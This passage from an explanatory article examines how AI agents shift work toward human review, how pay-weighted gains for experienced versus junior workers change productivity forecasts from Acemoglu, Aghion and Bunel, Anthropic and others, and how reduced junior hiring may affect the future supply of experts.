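### When the bottleneck moves

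Gains in finished work may grow, even though they are small today. Demirer and colleagues point out that autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents also work at later stages. In their data, supervised agents raised releases by about 20%, roughly twice what the fitted model allows even with unlimited code, so these agents probably help with more than writing code. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, as expected from tools that open pull requests themselves.

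Agents could take over more of the review next. In the researchers' model, AI-written work counts only after someone has reviewed it, so a tool that lets a reviewer approve twice as much per hour doubles the amount approved. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks. As the section on delegation explained, it is hard to know when less checking is safe.

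Dillon and colleagues expect larger changes once firms redesign their processes. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and new procedures before the benefits appeared in economic statistics. This is plausible, but people could use the same argument to explain away almost any disappointing result, so it needs evidence that firms have begun to reorganize.

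In the Danish survey, 93% of workers had tried a chatbot and 28% used one daily in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and offered training. Where employers did none of these things, the figures were 41% and 7%. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting AI into existing procedures. But even the workplaces that did all three had no detectable change in employment by the end of 2024. Encouragement and training evidently got people to use the tools, but that is a much smaller change than reassigning who approves work.

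### Who does the reviewing

Much of the new work is checking. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it, according to a report by The Decoder reposted by Human Progress. In the Danish survey, 35% of new AI-related tasks were quality review or ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of chatbots, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of them.

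Senior staff probably do much of the reviewing in many workplaces, because they know what a change might break and have the authority to approve it. The evidence is indirect. Humlum and Vestergaard sort the new tasks by occupation, not seniority, and Demirer and colleagues do not report how experienced the reviewers were.

If senior staff are the ones who do this work, individual measurements can give a badly wrong estimate of how AI affects them. For example, a team might have four junior programmers who each draft 5 changes a week and a senior programmer who takes an hour to review each draft. The senior spends 20 hours reviewing and another 20 finishing 5 changes of their own, so the team completes 25 changes a week. Then an AI agent doubles the juniors' drafts to 40 a week.

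| What the senior does | Juniors' changes completed | Senior's own changes | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Still reviews for 20 hours | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Reviews everything, for 40 hours | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reviews everything in 20 hours, with AI help | 40 | 5 | 45 |

In the second row, the juniors are twice as fast, but the team finishes nothing extra and 20 unreviewed drafts pile up every week. In the third, the team completes 60% more, but a study of individual output would show each junior's output doubling and the senior's falling to zero, even though the senior's reviewing made the gain possible. The senior keeps their own work only in the last row, and even there their personal output has not risen.

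The senior's time has become more valuable to the firm in all three cases, though there is no evidence in the Danish records that pay has risen as a result. The job may also have become less pleasant for anyone who prefers writing code to reviewing it. A firm in the situation described in the second row would gain nothing from buying the juniors a faster agent and would do better to train one of them to review code.

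## What this means for forecasts of growth and automation

Economists who forecast AI's effect on the economy often take an average saving from a few experiments and apply it to every worker whose tasks AI could help with. If experienced workers gain less than that average, these forecasts may be too high, especially because experienced workers tend to earn more. But small gains from assistance don't protect them from automation, because a firm may be able to use AI to do a task without them.

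### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The method relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

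For example, if a task makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.2% more productive.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break Acemoglu's calculation into four numbers and then replace three of them with their own.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
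| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

In Acemoglu's version, the first two numbers mean that AI affects 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy's tasks. The next two mean that these tasks become 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

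The 27% is the midpoint of two early results, 14% from customer support, which the researchers later revised to 15%, and 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. The first measures extra output per hour and the second measures time saved, but this hardly matters, since 14% more output per hour means about 12% less time per problem. The difference between the two tools matters more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) estimates that the model used in the writing experiment took about ten times as much computing to train as the one used in customer support.

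Acemoglu thinks even this forecast could be too high. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and tasks that depend more on context will be harder.

### If experienced workers gain less

If the 27% saving holds only for workers who earn a third of the wage bill, and experienced workers, who earn the rest, save 5%, the average saving is (27 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 12.3%. Acemoglu's forecast then falls from 0.7% to 0.32%. The table shows the result for other assumptions about the experienced group.

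| Saving for experienced workers | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0.23% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 0.32% |
| 15% | 19% | 0.50% |
| 27% | 27% | 0.70% |
| 40% | 35.7% | 0.93% |

The last row is what the judgement view would predict, with experienced workers gaining more than others.

Time savings should be weighted by pay because Hulten's theorem is based on costs, and an hour of a senior employee's time costs more. In an office with six juniors on $40,000 a year and four seniors on $120,000, the juniors are 60% of the staff but earn a third of the $720,000 wage bill. If AI saves 27% of the juniors' time and 5% of the seniors', the average saving weighted by headcount is 18.2%. But the office saves $64,800 of junior pay and $24,000 of senior pay, or 12.3% of the wage bill.

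The 5% is only an assumption, and the writing experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since strong writers saved about as much time as weak ones. The experimental averages also already include skilled workers, so a forecast that treats 27% as the newcomers' gain and then assumes a smaller gain for veterans may correct for experience twice. A better forecast would estimate the gain at each level of experience and weight it by the total earnings of workers at that level, but nobody has good enough data on current agents to do this.

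### The case for higher forecasts

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is almost ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because they think AI will affect more tasks. Their 60% comes from a study that rates the abilities a job needs rather than its separate tasks. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current costs. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year.

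Aghion and Bunel use a higher labour saving than Acemoglu, but this adds less to the difference between their forecasts. They include Peng and colleagues' web-server trial, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow. That trial is a poor guide to what experienced programmers save on their usual work. But even if AI saved only 5% on two thirds of the wage bill, Aghion and Bunel's forecast would be about 2.9% over ten years, four times Acemoglu's original figure. The number of tasks AI affects therefore matters more to this disagreement than how unequally workers gain.

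Aghion and Bunel also forecast growth from the effects of earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity wave of the 1920s and by 0.8 points during America's digital wave around 2000. If AI has a similar effect, annual productivity growth would rise by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This method doesn't require estimating what AI saves each worker, but it depends on AI resembling those technologies.

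Anthropic's forecast is based on how people used its own product, Claude. For *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI reduced the time needed by 80%. Applied across the economy, these estimates implied that labour productivity, or output per hour, would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. The equivalent for total factor productivity is about 1.1 points, about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. The calculation assumes that everyone adopts AI within the decade and that the models do not improve.

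Anthropic weights each occupation by its share of the wage bill, so one surgeon counts for more than one cashier. Within an occupation, though, it applies the same time saving to a newcomer and a 20-year veteran. Claude also tends to overestimate how long short tasks take, which could inflate the savings on an expert's routine work. If Claude estimates that a 10-minute job takes 20 minutes and the expert does it in 8 with AI, the saving appears to be 60% when it is really 20%. Anthropic also couldn't count the time people spent checking the results after the conversation ended.

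Anthropic (2026) revised the forecast in January. Multiplying each time saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task cut the extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using chat data, or to 1.0 using data from businesses that build Claude into their own software. Also allowing for bottleneck tasks within each job cut these figures to 0.8 and 0.6. The correction for success may still be too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time, when a failure can also lose time. In the earlier delegation example, the expert lost 15 minutes before noticing a failure and then had to repair it.

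Forecasts based on old experiments may also be too low because models keep improving. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by 8%. Ten years at that rate would cut it by 57%. Putting the newer savings into Acemoglu's formula produces a much higher forecast, but it still applies the same average to all workers.

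### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's economists now use much smaller savings per task than the 80% in the first forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from savings of 26–36% in 2026, based partly on field trials. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the unemployment figures.

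| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | Little effect | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups: those in "cognitive" occupations, such as management and office work, and everyone else. Workers within each group are identical and earn the same wage. The researchers acknowledge this simplification and suggest adding differences in tenure and skill later. In their model, a displaced specialist who finds work in the other group immediately earns the same as anyone else there, though real workers often lose pay when they change occupation.

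Acemoglu's calculation, Aghion and Bunel's version of it, and both Anthropic models therefore all assume that experienced workers gain as much as others doing the same kind of work. Aghion and Bunel have noted elsewhere that less productive workers gain most at first, but their formula doesn't account for this.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the three scenarios, expects slow growth for a different reason. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Large gains therefore have to wait until AI can do the vast majority of tasks. Jones accepts that AI is improving very fast, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest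 for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so plenty of one is a poor replacement for another. If AI made a share s of all tasks free and unlimited, while people did the same amount of everything else as before, total output would be multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating a tenth of tasks this way would raise output by 11%. Automating half would double it, and automating 90% would multiply it by ten. Most of the benefit comes from the last tasks to be automated. The result also depends on what displaced workers do next. If all the workers from the automated half could move to the other half and be just as productive there, output would quadruple instead of doubling.

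Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Yet their simulations suggest that output will be only about 4% higher by 2040, Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

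Critics expect much faster growth. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how long the weak links will last.

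Jones and Tonetti's argument concerns which tasks machines take over, so it doesn't depend on how much an assistant helps an experienced worker. But weak links make unequal gains more important. Suppose the economy spends equally on drafting, which AI makes 75% cheaper, and on expert decisions, which it doesn't change. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, decisions grow from half of spending to two thirds. Acemoglu's formula keeps the original weights, even though the work that AI helps least would gradually take up a larger share of spending.

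### Assistance and automation

Experiments so far have measured the savings when a person works with AI, which provides little evidence about whether a firm still needs that person. Even if an AI assistant doesn't speed up an expert at all, the same technology might do the whole task acceptably for a dollar.

Checking diagnostic images may be an example of this in Anthropic's data. In the first estimate, AI saved only about 20% of the time this task takes, probably because experts already do it quickly. In the January report, interpreting these images was among the tasks at which Claude often succeeded. A radiologist might therefore gain little from help with a task that AI could do alone. But a hospital would apply a much higher standard than success in a chat, so this is not evidence that AI can replace radiologists.

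This invented comparison uses the expert from the delegation example, who earns $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to do the task by hand. The AI costs $1 per task. The expert catches and repairs every failure, while failures go unnoticed when the AI works alone. For simplicity, no one has to describe the task to the AI when it works alone, as when customers' requests arrive on a standard form.

| Average cost per task | AI fails 40% of the time | AI fails 5% of the time |
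|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $20 | $20 |
| Expert with AI | $22 | $16.75 |
| AI alone, if a failure costs $30 | $13 | $2.50 |
| AI alone, if a failure costs $500 | $201 | $26 |

Assistance from the less reliable AI slows the expert down and costs the firm money. The firm would still save money by replacing the expert with that AI if each failure cost it only $30. A trial that measured only the expert's speed would show a small slowdown but would not show that the job was at risk.

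Replacing workers with AI can also hurt them a lot while adding little to growth. If AI does a $20 task for $19, the firm saves $1 and the worker loses $20 of paid work. Korinek and colleagues use Acemoglu and Restrepo's phrase "so-so automation" for cases where displacement outweighs a modest gain in productivity. A low growth forecast therefore doesn't mean that few people will lose their jobs.

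The difference between assistance and automation may also affect growth. In a simulation by the research organisation RAND, economies that embraced AI agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than those that limited AI to tools. That figure depends on assumptions about what agents will be able to do, and it assumes that people solve the safety problems.

### Why firms may still need experts to check

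The main argument against rapidly replacing experts is that someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. In the table, when a failure costs $500, the expert alone is cheapest if the AI fails often, and the expert with AI is cheapest if it rarely fails. With the better AI, keeping the expert saves money whenever a missed failure costs more than $315. Many mistakes in payroll, medicine or bank software could cost much more than that.

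Checking may not preserve as many jobs, though. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models an AI that does several steps in a row while a person verifies only the end result. If each of five steps takes 8 minutes to check, checking them all takes 40 minutes, while checking only the end result might take 10. One expert could then oversee about four times as much work. But errors build up. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time, and a mistake in the second step may be hard to spot in the end result.

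How AI affects experts' pay also depends on which tasks it takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson, who find that automating the less expert parts of a job raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating the expert parts lowers it. Two examples from Anthropic may fit this pattern. AI could take over a real estate manager's record-keeping and leave the negotiations, or it could plan a travel agent's itineraries and leave the agent to print tickets.

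### Hiring fewer juniors

Some American evidence suggests that the spread of AI has coincided with less hiring of newcomers. In a policy paper from June, Anthropic (2026) notes that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen weaker employment growth. Firms might have been expected to hire more newcomers, who often gain most from AI assistance, because a junior with a good assistant can do more of a senior's work for less pay.

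The paper cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records from ADP. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

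Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They used résumés and job advertisements covering about 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than dismissals.

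The timing is a problem for both studies. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts the young most. Controlling for firm-wide changes doesn't remove this effect if a firm cuts junior programmers but keeps hiring junior sales staff. The decline also began when the tools were much weaker than today's agents. A firm that advertises for an AI specialist may also be reorganising in other ways.

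The Danish study found no detectable effect of chatbots on employment by the end of 2024. American firms may have reacted differently, since they can usually hire and dismiss workers more freely. The two American studies are reasonable evidence that something has changed for young workers in exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the change.

If AI is the cause, the results fit the distinction between assisting workers and automating their work. The tool may help a junior more than a senior on the same task and still lead the firm to hire fewer juniors, because it does much of a junior's job alone. Seniors still choose the tasks and check the output.

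### Where future experts would come from

Most experts learned by doing the simpler work that firms now give to AI. Suppose a firm has 50 experts, loses 10% of them each year and replaces them with people it hired as juniors eight years earlier. If it halves junior hiring today, it will still have 50 experts for the next eight years, but the number will then fall towards 25. If the firm waits until it notices the shortage to hire more juniors, they will take another eight years to become experts.

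Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor. Governments or whole industries could share the cost, as some already do with apprenticeships.

AI could reduce the problem by helping people learn faster. The customer-support study found some signs of this, but the consultants who did data science with ChatGPT learned no more than those who worked without it. Firms may also need fewer experts in eight years if agents keep improving. Planning on that is risky, because firms would have few people left who could tell whether the agents were good enough.

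### What the national figures show

According to Anthropic's first estimate, US output per hour has grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 2019, compared with 2.1% since 1947. When Anthropic published those figures in late 2025, they showed no sign of the large acceleration it forecast, but that forecast assumed adoption would spread over a decade. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be far too small to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

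Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the labour market had so far been relatively small in national data, even though AI use had grown quickly. They think the effects may stay small, or the country may be at the very start of a much larger change. Even a clear fall in office jobs would not show which is right, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also cause one.

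Brown reports that workers' share of national income reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter. Automation would tend to cause such a decline, but the share was already falling before firms used much AI.

None of these figures separates experienced workers from newcomers, and changes in who has a job can distort output per hour. Suppose a firm has ten juniors who each produce $40 of output an hour and ten seniors who each produce $80. The average is $60. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 3.7%, to about $62, although nobody works any faster. A fall in junior hiring could therefore look like a productivity gain from AI.

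It is also too early to tell from national totals which forecast is right. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them comes after 2027. Researchers could learn more from payroll records that show each worker's time in the job, linked to records of AI use. They could then see whether output rose because veterans worked faster, because juniors caught up, or because the firm had stopped hiring juniors.
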